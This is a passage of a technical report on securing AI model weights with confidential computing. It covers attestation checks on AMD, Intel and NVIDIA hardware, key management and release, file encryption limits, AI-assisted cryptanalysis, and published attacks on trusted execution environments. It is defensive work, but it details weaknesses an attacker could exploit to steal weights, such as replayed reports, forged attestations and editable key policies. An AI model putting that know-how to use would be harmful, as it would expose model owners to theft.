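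If the same model needs half the total capacity, the NVIDIA systems can serve only 57 percent of its users. The owner then has to buy more of those systems, limit access to the model or relax the rule. An owner with strict requirements would also have to exclude Hopper chips, which leave NVLink unencrypted, and this would make the shortage worse.

Servers are also hard to share. For its confidential containers, NVIDIA requires every accelerator on a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to one virtual machine (*Supported Platforms*). The example model needs at least 11 B200s, so it would occupy two servers with 16 in total. The owner can use the spare memory for conversations but can't give the spare chips to an unprotected job.

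Poor software can reduce capacity more than any of these factors. A service that needs 10,000 accelerators without protection would need about 10,500 if it lost 5 percent of its capacity and about 16,400 if it lost 39 percent. An owner should therefore test its own serving software before concluding that confidential computing is too expensive.

If the owner accepts a weaker design on the remaining chips, it loses almost no capacity. It relies on Nitro for Trainium, on SEV-TIO for AMD where a cloud supports it, and on a protected host machine for TPUs. This is sensible for an older model whose theft would cause limited harm. It is riskier for a model that a state badly wants, because the weights are readable on chips that were never designed to keep the provider out.

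The owner can also press vendors for better chips, which takes years but does not reduce capacity in the meantime. NVIDIA began researching confidential computing around 2019 because one customer asked for it, according to elsiejang1, and shipped the first confidential accelerator in July 2023. Google DeepMind included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level in May 2024, but more than two years later Google still lists its first such TPU as coming soon. Buyers of a million chips probably have more influence than that NVIDIA customer did, but mainly before they commit to an order. They therefore have to put their demands, such as those in the draft SL5 standard, into contracts for chips that will run models they have not yet trained.

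## Checking a machine before it receives the weights

Before a machine receives the key to the weights, a program called the verifier requests a signed attestation from the machine and compares it with values the owner has approved. Even if the contract specifies chips with a TEE, the owner needs this check to establish what each server is currently running. The provider may have left the protection off or started an outdated version of the serving program, or an intruder may have replaced that program.

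### The check, step by step

Asad and colleagues describe the sequence for AMD's SEV-SNP, and Intel's TDX follows the same outline.

Measurement starts before the virtual machine runs. AMD's separate security processor loads the first pages of memory one at a time and adds each to a running hash:

Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, hash of page n, its address, its type, its permissions)

The final value is the launch digest. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, produces a different digest. The digest normally covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, a small start-up file system and the processor's initial state. It does not cover programs that the machine later reads from a disk or downloads, which may include the serving program. An owner can extend this coverage to the disk by including a hash of the whole disk in the measured material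 and having the kernel check each block against it.

The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine creates a temporary key for its connection to the verifier, hashes the key together with the challenge, and puts the result in a 64-byte field of the report. The challenge shows that the report is new, and the key ties the report to this connection so an impostor cannot present another machine's report as its own.

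The security processor signs a report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the launch digest, the 64 bytes, firmware versions, usually a chip identifier, and settings such as whether debugging is allowed and whether the processor hides ciphertext from the hypervisor.

Next the verifier checks that the signature comes from an AMD chip. The chip derives its signing key from its firmware version and from secrets that AMD fused into it during manufacture, so a firmware update changes the key. AMD's root key certifies a key for each processor family, and that key certifies the chip's key. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, since someone who controls the network could substitute a false one during a download. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates.

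A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. The verifier must also compare the report's contents with the approved values and reject the machine if any required field does not match.

By then a modified program is already running, although it has no weights yet. The owner can keep it from starting by signing the expected digest in advance, because the security processor will then launch only a program that matches.

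An NVIDIA accelerator goes through its own check. Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates, two from the accelerator and three from NVIDIA's driver. The verifier follows the chain, checks the signature on the accelerator's report, and compares its measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver. If they match, the user can switch the accelerator to its ready state.

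### An example with one bad field

The values below are invented, and the firmware version is a single number for simplicity. AMD's real one combines four or five.

| Field | Approved value | Value received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | 7c1e…a94 | 7c1e…a94 | Pass |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Pass |
| Hash of challenge and connection key | 51d0…3be | 51d0…3be | Pass |
| Firmware version behind the signing key | 24 or later | 24 in the report, 22 in AMD's certificate | **Fail** |
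| Accelerator measurements | NVIDIA's reference values | Identical | Pass |

The verifier must refuse this machine even though the launch digest is right and the signature is valid. The report lists version 24, but AMD issued the certificate for version 22, so the reported version is false. An attacker who has taken over flawed firmware can write any number into the report but cannot alter AMD's certificate.

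Meta made this mistake in WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI models on users' messages inside AMD and NVIDIA TEEs. Meta hired outside auditors before launching it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system accepted the version number in the report without comparing it with the certificate. Meta now reads the number from the certificate and enforces a minimum.

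A legitimate machine may report two different firmware versions. After an update, it may run new firmware while still signing with the key for the old version, because AMD needs time to issue new certificates. The attestation report lists the running version and the signing version separately. The verifier should apply its minimum to the signing version, which must match the certificate.

### Combining processor and accelerator reports

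Genuine reports from the processor and the accelerator do not show that both are in the same server. A dishonest host could pair an approved virtual machine's report with one from a correctly configured accelerator elsewhere, while the virtual machine sends the weights to a different accelerator. Giving both devices the same challenge does not solve this, because the host can forward the challenge to the accelerator elsewhere.

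The approved code inside the virtual machine can link the two reports. It fetches the accelerator's report over its own encrypted session with the device, then includes a hash of that report in the 64 bytes that the processor signs. The verifier can rely on this link because the launch digest identifies the code that made it.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential machines under Kubernetes, takes a similar approach. It treats the processor as the anchor, adds the accelerator's evidence to the server's combined report, and has one service check everything. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for the result of such a combined check. The draft, by authors at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, covers Intel processors with NVIDIA accelerators in Azure.

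The 2-terabyte example model occupies two servers with eight B200s each. Its owner would need two virtual machine reports and 16 accelerator reports, and should withhold the key until all 18 pass.

### What a passed check proves

A passed check shows that a chip with a valid key, running a known firmware version, launched a known set of bytes and signed a fresh challenge, but not that those bytes are safe. If the approved program has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the launch digest still matches. The digest also stays the same if someone breaks into the program later, so repeating the check would not reveal the break-in. TDX has additional registers for code loaded after launch, but they record only what the software inside the virtual machine measures.

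A machine can also pass attestation while being open to attack through material that the measurement doesn't cover. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system loaded configuration files after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run unapproved code. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have supplied false tables that gave it access to protected memory. Meta restricted what the configuration files may contain and wrote a start-up program that checks the tables.

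These were two of the 28 issues the audit found, eight of them severe. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four; the other eight were minor or informational. The audited system protects users' messages, but a system that protects weights on the same hardware could easily contain the same mistakes.

Attestation also doesn't show that the hardware is free from tampering. Researchers with physical access have extracted signing keys, which an attacker can use to forge reports that pass every verification step. The owner therefore needs other evidence that the server is in a guarded building.

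### Tying a report to a known data centre

An ordinary attestation report does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator can therefore present a valid report while running the workload on hardware in an unguarded place. The paper's remedy, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a server started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key. DCEA checks that the TPM's records match the measurements in the TEE's report. A match links the confidential virtual machine to one of the provider's servers.

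The researchers built DCEA for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers for later-loaded code that the comparison needs.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method without the TPM. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The verifier performs the normal check, then looks for the same identifier in the organisation's certificate. In tests this added about 5 milliseconds. When a machine is sold or retired, the organisation revokes the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

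Sakurai compares the main alternatives:

| Scheme | Link between machine and organisation | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A signing key tied to a cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner's signature on Intel's machine identifier | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation's signature on the processor's identifier | Relies on that organisation's physical security |
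| DCEA | A TPM key certified by the provider | Each TPM signature takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, and TPMs have flaws of their own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A shared register of processors and their locations | Costly witnessing, and a majority vote for each addition |

An owner may be unable to use TEE Anchor with some cloud providers. Asad and colleagues note that TEE Anchor needs to identify the individual chip, and that some providers use VLEK because its certificates do not identify it.

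All these schemes protect best against an outsider who runs a compromised machine and passes it off as one of Google's or Microsoft's, and much less against an attacker inside the data centre. Sakurai leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. That assumption is plausible for a provider's management, but it offers less reassurance about a bribed technician or a government that can compel the provider to cooperate.

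A processor's certificate proves only that the organisation once registered it. If someone removes the server, the certificate remains valid until the organisation notices and revokes it. A company with data centres in several countries would have to issue separate certificates for each site so that the owner of the weights could tell the sites apart. The owner could also keep a list of accelerators, since NVIDIA gives each one its own identity certificate.

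*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to identify an accelerator by small timing differences in its memory and by its position on the network. The method needs no TEE and works on consumer cards, so it can help a customer check what they have rented, but it cannot replace hardware protection.

### From audited source code to an approved binary

The launch digest is a fingerprint of compiled code, but auditors mostly read source code. An intruder on the build server could insert a function that sends out the weights, and the owner would then approve the digest of the altered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to check that the binary matches the source.

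With a reproducible build, several parties can compile the same source and compare the results byte for byte. Compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging the TEE image must all be reproducible. A file timestamp or a library without a fixed version can change the digest.

If the build is not reproducible, analysts can examine the binary with tools such as BinDiff and look for anything that does not match the source code. This takes skill, and they may miss a small change. The third option is to use a binary from an independent organisation or an open-source project, which the publisher or the project's community has checked by one of the other two methods. The owner then has to confirm that somebody did the check.

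No single party should control the build. A service provider that compiles the program alone could secretly add a function that reveals the weights, and a model owner could add one that reveals the provider's and users' data. Similarly, within a company, separate teams can compile the program on separate machines so that one dishonest engineer cannot change it unnoticed.

A reproducible build detects changes made between source and binary, but it doesn't detect bad source code. If two teams both include a poisoned library such as torchtriton, they get identical binaries with the same malicious code. Shared build tools are also a danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

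Some companies will not show their source code to the other parties. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running both the build and the audit inside a TEE, which issues a certificate about the result without disclosing the code. A neutral company should host this TEE, because a developer with physical access could forge certificates and a hostile host could steal the code. The paper suggests cloud providers for this role. A provider that also serves the model is hardly neutral, so the owner would do better to choose a different one.

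Few systems meet the full standard. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress but still finds complete reproducibility difficult. NCC Group (2025), which audited the same WhatsApp system, concluded that full transparency would require every file and binary to be open-source and covered by attestation. A weight owner doesn't need the code to be public, but it does need to read and rebuild everything inside the TEE, and parts of NVIDIA's CUDA are closed. Azure's confidential virtual machines used to contain closed Microsoft code, which caused the same problem. Rezabek and colleagues explain that outsiders could not calculate that code's expected measurement.

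### Several clouds and several verifiers

An owner that uses several clouds has to read several kinds of report:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement at start | One launch digest | One launch measurement | Firmware and configuration |
| Registers for later code | None | Four | Not applicable |
| Unique identifier | CHIP_ID | PPID | Device identity certificate |
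| Root of the certificate chain | AMD | Intel | NVIDIA |

Formats also change within one manufacturer's range. AMD's newer processors arrange the firmware version differently from older ones, and a verifier that reads both the same way may apply the wrong minimum version. Amazon's Nitro uses another format, and its signature traces back to Amazon, not to an independent chip maker.

Updates increase the number of approved values. Suppose an owner uses five providers, and each runs two versions each of the processor firmware, the accelerator firmware and the serving program during an update. The owner then has 30 values to maintain and 40 possible combinations to test. Healthy machines cannot start if the owner withdraws the old values too early, but machines with known flaws keep receiving the key if it waits too long.

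The owner also has to decide who runs the verifier, because whoever runs it can approve any machine. Using the cloud provider's verifier is convenient but makes the owner depend on that provider again. The chip makers are a more natural choice, since the owner already relies on their hardware. According to Intel, NVIDIA's service fetches the reference values, checks for revocation, compares the evidence with those values and returns a signed result.

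A chip maker's service can be unavailable when the owner needs it. For a combined check, Intel's service examines the processor's report and forwards the accelerator's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns no approval, and after a long delay the challenge may expire. New machines then cannot start, perhaps during a surge in demand. Skipping the accelerator check until the service recovers would restore capacity but give an attacker a reason to cause outages.

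An owner has the most control when it runs its own verifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that validating attestations correctly is difficult to engineer and has many security pitfalls. The owner also still needs certificates, revocation lists and reference values from each chip maker. Running a verifier is probably worth the effort for a company that protects a frontier model at many sites, if outside specialists test the verifier.

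Common formats would reduce some of this work. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the confidential computing company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed TRACE, an open format for evidence about confidential workloads. The Linux Foundation took it over in August 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). A shared format makes reports easier to read, but the owner still has to decide which firmware and signers to trust.

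### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE released a standard for this kind of check, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for a model's developer to set the conditions for decrypting its weights on someone else's machines. The standard is aimed at customers who want to run a valuable model on infrastructure they control, including national clouds. So far it consists of a preview specification, a Python toolkit and a set of tests.

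The protected program asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor then produces an attestation that ties the challenge to a measurement of the program and to a temporary key. The accelerator does the same if the conditions require it. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this program can decrypt it.

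The developer can withdraw access later, which stops the broker from releasing the key again. But a machine that has already decrypted the weights keeps them in memory until the program stops or erases them.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also built the toolkit twice independently and got identical output across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that the build is reproducible.

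The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. It runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. Passing them shows that the reference code follows its own rules. An owner that wants to use the standard for a model on B200s would have to test it on those servers with real attestation reports. OPAQUE acknowledges that even then, the broker could not distinguish a legitimate signing key from one an attacker had extracted from a chip.

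### Ordinary failures

Most of the following failures cause no outage. The owner finds them only by looking at the right record.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Debug mode left on | The debug field in an accepted report reads "on" |
| Stale approved values | Newly updated machines fail, or a withdrawn release still passes |
| Revoked firmware still accepted | Accepted reports contain versions below the chip maker's current minimum, or signatures from revoked keys |
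| Retired TEE program still trusted | The key service logs a request from a program that the owner no longer runs |
| Old report accepted again | The same challenge appears in two accepted requests, or the report contains none |

Intel advises never trusting a TEE with secrets while debugging is possible. Developers need debug mode for testing, so the danger is that a test setting reaches the live service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the verifier releases the key to even one machine in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt the weights outside a TEE.

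The owner should remove a program's measurement from the approved list on the day it retires that program. Retired programs are easy to forget, and an attacker who has kept an old version with a known flaw can start it on genuine hardware, pass the check if its measurement is still on the list, and exploit the flaw once the key arrives. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the WhatsApp audits found a similar gap that would have let an attacker keep using once-approved software after it turned out to be vulnerable.

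An attacker who can reuse an attestation report needs only one break-in to gain lasting access. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's attestation reports contained no timestamp or challenge, so someone who had compromised a TEE once could have saved its report and keys and run a fake server anywhere. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report.

Trail of Bits thinks tests with deliberately bad inputs would have caught many of the problems at WhatsApp. A model owner can run similar tests by regularly sending its verifier attestation reports that should fail: one from a machine with debugging on, one from a machine with outdated firmware, one that reuses an old challenge, and one that pairs a processor with an accelerator from another server. If the verifier accepts any of them, the owner should stop releasing keys until it fixes the fault.

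## Holding and releasing the decryption keys

A machine that passes attestation normally gets the key that decrypts the weights from a key management system (KMS). Anyone else who gets that key and a copy of the encrypted file can read the weights without attacking a TEE.

### Envelope encryption

Model owners commonly encrypt weights in two layers, a method called envelope encryption. A random data key, typically 256 bits long, encrypts the 2-terabyte weight file. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key and stays in the key management service (KMS). The owner can store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted file because neither is any use without the wrapping key.

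The KMS then handles only 32 bytes per release, and the serving machine does the heavy decryption. Replacing the wrapping key also takes little work, since the KMS only wraps the data key again and the file doesn't change. Replacing the data key means encrypting all 2 terabytes again. That takes about seven minutes at an assumed 5 gigabytes per second, so most of the work is distributing the new file and deleting the old copies.

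Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a good KMS never reveals its keys and allows only a few operations, such as "decrypt". An attacker therefore can't find a wrapping key in the serving software and needs permission under the KMS's policy to use one.

### Splitting the 2-terabyte file

The usual way to encrypt such a file is AES-GCM. AES is the standard symmetric cipher, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. GCM is a way of applying it to long messages, and it adds a tag that reveals any change to the data. The NIST standard for GCM, Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, limits one message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits:

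(2³⁹ − 256) ÷ 8 = 2³⁶ − 32 = 68,719,476,704 bytes.

That is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). An internet specification for AES-GCM gives a limit one byte too high, an error Smith (2017) reported in *RFC Errata*.

The limit comes from a 32-bit counter. GCM combines each 16-byte block of the file with a different mask, which it computes from the key, the counter and a nonce (a number used only once). After about 4.3 billion blocks the counter would start again and the masks would repeat. The example file therefore needs at least 30 pieces:

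2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 68,719,476,704 ≈ 29.1.

Smaller pieces are more practical, because a machine should not use any part of a piece until it has checked the tag that covers the whole piece. Splitting the file into 1 GiB pieces produces 1,863 of them.

| Limit in the NIST standard | Value | Example file in 1 GiB pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one message | Just under 64 GiB | 1 GiB |
| Messages per key, with random nonces | 2³², about 4.3 billion | 1,863 |
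| Suggested total per key | 2⁶⁴ blocks, about 295 exabytes | 0.000002 exabytes |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's limits, especially if one key encrypts many models. By NIST's figures, however, one key could encrypt this file more than 100 million times, so the total amount of data is not an obstacle. Encrypting too much data in one piece and reusing a nonce are more realistic mistakes.

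*AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2025), a draft on how much data one key should encrypt, allows each nonce to be used only once with the same key in AES-GCM. If the owner uses piece numbers as nonces and later encrypts a retrained version with the same key and numbering, the masks repeat, and someone who knows one version can work out the other from the two ciphertexts. Dworkin adds that repeated nonces can let an attacker forge data that passes the tag check. Using a new data key for every version avoids both problems. The tag should also cover the model version and piece number, so that nobody can swap in a piece from elsewhere unnoticed.

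A future standard may make splitting the file unnecessary. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM with a 64-bit counter, which would fit the whole file into one message. As of June 2026, NIST had not written a draft.

### The release exchange

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the TEE gets the data key as follows:

1. The program connects to the KMS through the host's software, using TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic.
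2. It creates a one-time key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and includes the public key in its attestation.
3. It sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the attestation, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.

The program can now decrypt the weights, and it should then erase the data key and the private key. The host carries every message in this exchange and might get around TLS, for example with a false certificate. Even then, it would capture only an encrypted reply, which it could not read without the private key held in the TEE.

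A hostile host can also pose as the KMS and send malformed replies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in the program's KMS client among the ways to break into a TEE, so the client needs the same scrutiny as the code that loads the weights.

In NVIDIA's design, an agent in the virtual machine sends attestation evidence to a key broker, which has an attestation service check it. If the machine passes, the broker issues a token that the agent uses to request a particular key. The broker then fetches that key from a KMS and delivers it to the virtual machine. An owner can therefore keep using a KMS that does not support attestation. But that KMS has to trust the broker, so an intruder who controls the broker may be able to request keys without any TEE.

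### Three places to run the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the KMS. RAND's SL4 condition requires the key to originate in the TEE and exist only there.

| Location | Who could still obtain the key | Engineering required | SL4 condition on the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting cloud's own KMS | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account there | Least, because some services already check attestation | Not met |
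| A system the owner runs elsewhere | The owner's KMS administrators, that system's host, or an intruder | Key storage, attestation checks and a secure external connection | Not met |
| Inside the serving TEE | Anyone who defeats the TEE or the program in it | Most, because the key must also survive restarts | Met |

If the owner keeps the keys in the hosting cloud's own KMS, the provider has both the encrypted weights file and the system that can decrypt it. The provider has physical and network access to the KMS, so it could bypass the key-release policy. Confidential computing would prevent the provider's hypervisor from reading the weights while the model runs, but the provider could still decrypt the stored file. This option makes sense for an owner that trusts the provider as a company and mainly worries about individual employees.

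An owner-run key management service (KMS) keeps the decryption key separate from the encrypted weights, so taking over the cloud account is no longer enough to change the key-release policy. The owner's own administrators can still change it, and so can someone who steals their logins. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore go too far when they write that an owner-run KMS eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy.

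The owner could run this KMS on a second cloud, whose operator would then have access to the key. That is tolerable if the second cloud has no copy of the weights, but a company with nine hosts may have trouble finding a suitable cloud without one. Such a company would do better to keep the KMS in its own building, on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use keys without revealing them.

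In the third option, the key is created inside the TEE and never leaves it. Some confidential virtual machines have no protected permanent storage, so the program has to keep the key in encrypted memory and stay running. If the server restarts, the key is lost, the stored file can't be decrypted, and the owner has to send the weights again from another copy, which needs equally strong protection. For SL4 and SL5 models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying unencrypted copies after preparing the model for service, or training the model inside a TEE from the start.

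On current hardware, the third option, in which the key never leaves its TEE, protects the key from an attacker with physical access who can forge an attestation. An outside KMS would release the key to that attacker. However, the third option also keeps the key in memory for as long as the machine runs, and small secrets are the data most exposed to attacks on encrypted memory. With an owner-run KMS, the program can erase the key after loading.

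For a model deployed at many sites, an owner-run KMS is probably the best of the three options today. It keeps the key out of the provider's hands and lets the owner restart machines easily, but it does not meet SL4 as RAND wrote it.

### Whoever can edit the policy can decrypt

A policy may allow only an approved TEE to use the key, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. In their example, an attacker does this without compromising the TEE hardware. The attacker takes over a model owner's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights and their key, and adds decryption access for themselves.

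A company might find that nobody on its staff has permission to decrypt the weights but 30 people could grant it to themselves. The company should count all 30 as having access. It should also count anyone who can appoint policy editors or add a program to the verifier's approved list. Engineers who release new serving software often need to add programs to that list, so permission to do so tends to spread.

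The owner can require a second person to approve each change to the key-release policy and delay changes long enough for someone to notice them. It can also deny policy editors access to the encrypted files, so that an attacker with one stolen login can't get both the keys and the files. None of these measures helps if the provider controls the KMS and ignores the policy.

### Separate keys for each provider and site

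Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model. For an owner with 20 sites, the cleanest arrangement is a separate data key and wrapping key for each. A thief still needs only one site's file and key to steal the weights, but a key from one site cannot decrypt a file copied from another, and the owner can cut off one site without affecting the others.

It takes less work to encrypt the model once with a shared data key and wrap that key separately for each site. All sites can then store the same file. But if the data key leaks anywhere, it can be used to decrypt every copy, and the owner has to re-encrypt the model for all 20 sites.

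To revoke a site's access, the owner first disables its wrapping key, which stops new machines there from loading the model. Machines already running keep their decrypted weights, so the owner has to shut them down. The owner can order the program on each machine to erase the weights and exit, but a hostile provider controls when the program runs and could suspend it first. The owner then deletes the site's encrypted files and destroys its keys. These steps don't protect an encrypted file that someone copied earlier if the data key had already leaked.

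Creating the keys is also a convenient time to approve a new site, because until then the site can store only ciphertext it cannot open. The team that needs more computing capacity should not be able to approve the site alone. Someone responsible for security should first check the hardware, the firmware, the location and what access the provider's staff have, and should set an expiry date for the approval so that a temporary site does not become permanent through neglect.

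### Outages, logs and an offline KMS

If a central KMS fails, machines that have already loaded the weights keep working, but no machine can start. Suppose 1,000 serving units each restart once a week on average, so about six restart every hour. During a six-hour outage, about 36 units, or 3.6 percent, would fail to come back. The owner could probably tolerate that. Losing power at a site during the outage would be much worse, because every unit there would stay down until the KMS recovered.

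A second KMS in each region reduces this risk but gives attackers another target. If each regional system holds only the keys for its own sites, a break-in exposes fewer files.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. Each entry should identify the site, the chip, the program's measurement and the policy in force. The owner can then compare the log with its own record of restarts. If seven units restarted at a site and the log shows eight key releases, the eighth needs explaining. The log must be stored where neither the KMS administrators nor the provider can alter it. Even then, a provider that extracts a wrapping key directly from its own KMS leaves no entry.

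For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a machine has to load the weights. This suits a small service. If ten units restart together once a month and loading takes an hour, the KMS is online about 0.14 percent of the time, and staff can watch every request. The 1,000-unit service restarts a unit every ten minutes, so its KMS would never be offline. The owner could instead keep spare units loaded and restart failed ones in a daily window, but the spares would occupy accelerators and put more copies of the weights in memory.

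### Why stolen ciphertext still matters

An attacker may copy the encrypted file now and wait for a way to open it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A later break-in at the KMS, a new attack on the cryptography, or a quantum computer could provide one. Two terabytes cost very little to store, and the owner can't change the key on a stolen copy.

The data key has to stay secret for as long as the weights matter, which can be many years for a dangerous model. When the owner retires a model, it should destroy the data key and every wrapping key that could recover it, so that an attacker who later breaks into the KMS can't use it to decrypt the weights.

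How long the ciphertext stays safe depends on both symmetric and public-key cryptography. Public-key cryptography, which uses a public key and a matching private key, relies on a mathematical problem that is hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a large number.

| Part of the system | Kind of cryptography | What an attacker gains by breaking it later |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Symmetric | The weights in any stolen copy |
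| Wrapped data key | Usually symmetric | The data key for a stolen copy |
| TLS connection and delivery of the data key | Public-key to set up, then symmetric | The data key from any recorded exchange |
| Attestation signatures | Public-key | The ability to forge attestations from then on |

The host's software carries both the encrypted weights and the key exchange, so a dishonest provider could record both and later decrypt the weights by breaking only the public-key part of the exchange. Signatures don't carry the same risk, because a forged attestation is useful only while a KMS still accepts it.

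### What AI-assisted cryptanalysis changed in 2026

The encryption of the weight file itself still looks safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. The attacker must choose 2¹⁰⁵ inputs and have them encrypted, but the example file contains only about 2³⁷ blocks, and a thief cannot choose any of them. The attack does not break full AES-128, and AES-256 has 14 rounds.

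*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, explains why public-key methods are more exposed than symmetric ciphers. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy and hard to untangle, but public-key schemes need neatly structured mathematical problems, and few people have studied even the older ones thoroughly.

HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, fits that argument. In the same work, Anthropic found an attack that halved its effective key length. Recovering a key for the smallest version now takes 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, HAWK would need keys twice as long to compensate, which removes much of its appeal, and it is now very unlikely to become a standard. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no weights, but it is a reason to be wary of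 relying on a single new scheme.

RSA is an older public-key method based on factoring. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of an 896-bit challenge number, having found them with Claude in September. *New RSA number factored* equates the previous record, 862 bits, to a 74-bit symmetric key, far weaker than the 256-bit keys that protect weights. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind also made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper in November. An owner should remove any 1,024-bit keys left in old equipment. These results did not enable ordinary computers to break 2,048-bit keys.

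More important for key release, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. But they support a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses, so the problem probably lies in older public-key methods. If so, someone who has recorded a key exchange may be able to recover the key without waiting for a quantum computer. Both companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedules.

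ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum replacement standard for exchanging keys, relies on mathematical structures called lattices. In November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM with this attack. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum standards, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

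A model owner's most urgent change is to protect the TLS connection and the one-time key in this way. The owner should then create new data keys and re-encrypt the weights, because an attacker may have recorded the old keys in transit. Files stolen before the change remain at risk.

SEV-SNP and TDX sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys, another older public-key method, and only the chip makers can change that. Until they do, the KMS can require a second condition that a forged report would not meet, such as a matching restart order from the owner's scheduling system.

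## Published attacks on trusted execution environments

An attacker who can forge an attestation report, or read the TEE's memory after the key arrives, can obtain the weights even if the key management system works as designed. Researchers have done both on AMD and Intel server processors. Some of their attacks require only control of the host's software, which a dishonest engineer at the cloud provider or a remote intruder might have, while others require opening the server.

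### Reading secrets from ciphertext

On many AMD processors, the hypervisor can see a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext. The encryption is deterministic, so the hypervisor can spot repeated values. In 2021 a team led by Yinqian Zhang showed in *CIPHERLEAKS* that a malicious host could use these patterns to steal private keys from constant-time code, which programmers write so that its timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and gave software developers guidance on reducing what the ciphertext reveals.

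In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) exploited the hypervisor's permission to move a virtual machine's encrypted pages within memory. They recovered kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords, and hijacked a web session.

AMD's remedy is ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. AMD introduced it with Zen 5. Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers support SEV-SNP but lack ciphertext hiding, so their owners have to rely on carefully written software.

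Intel's design protected ciphertext better from the start. Wilke, whose dissertation covers several attacks on TEEs, explains that SGX and TDX stop host software from both reading and writing a TEE's ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP restricted only writing.

### Attacks on the start-up of SEV-SNP

AMD's separate security processor has to set up the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of who owns each page of memory, before any confidential virtual machine starts. Several attacks interfere with this setup.

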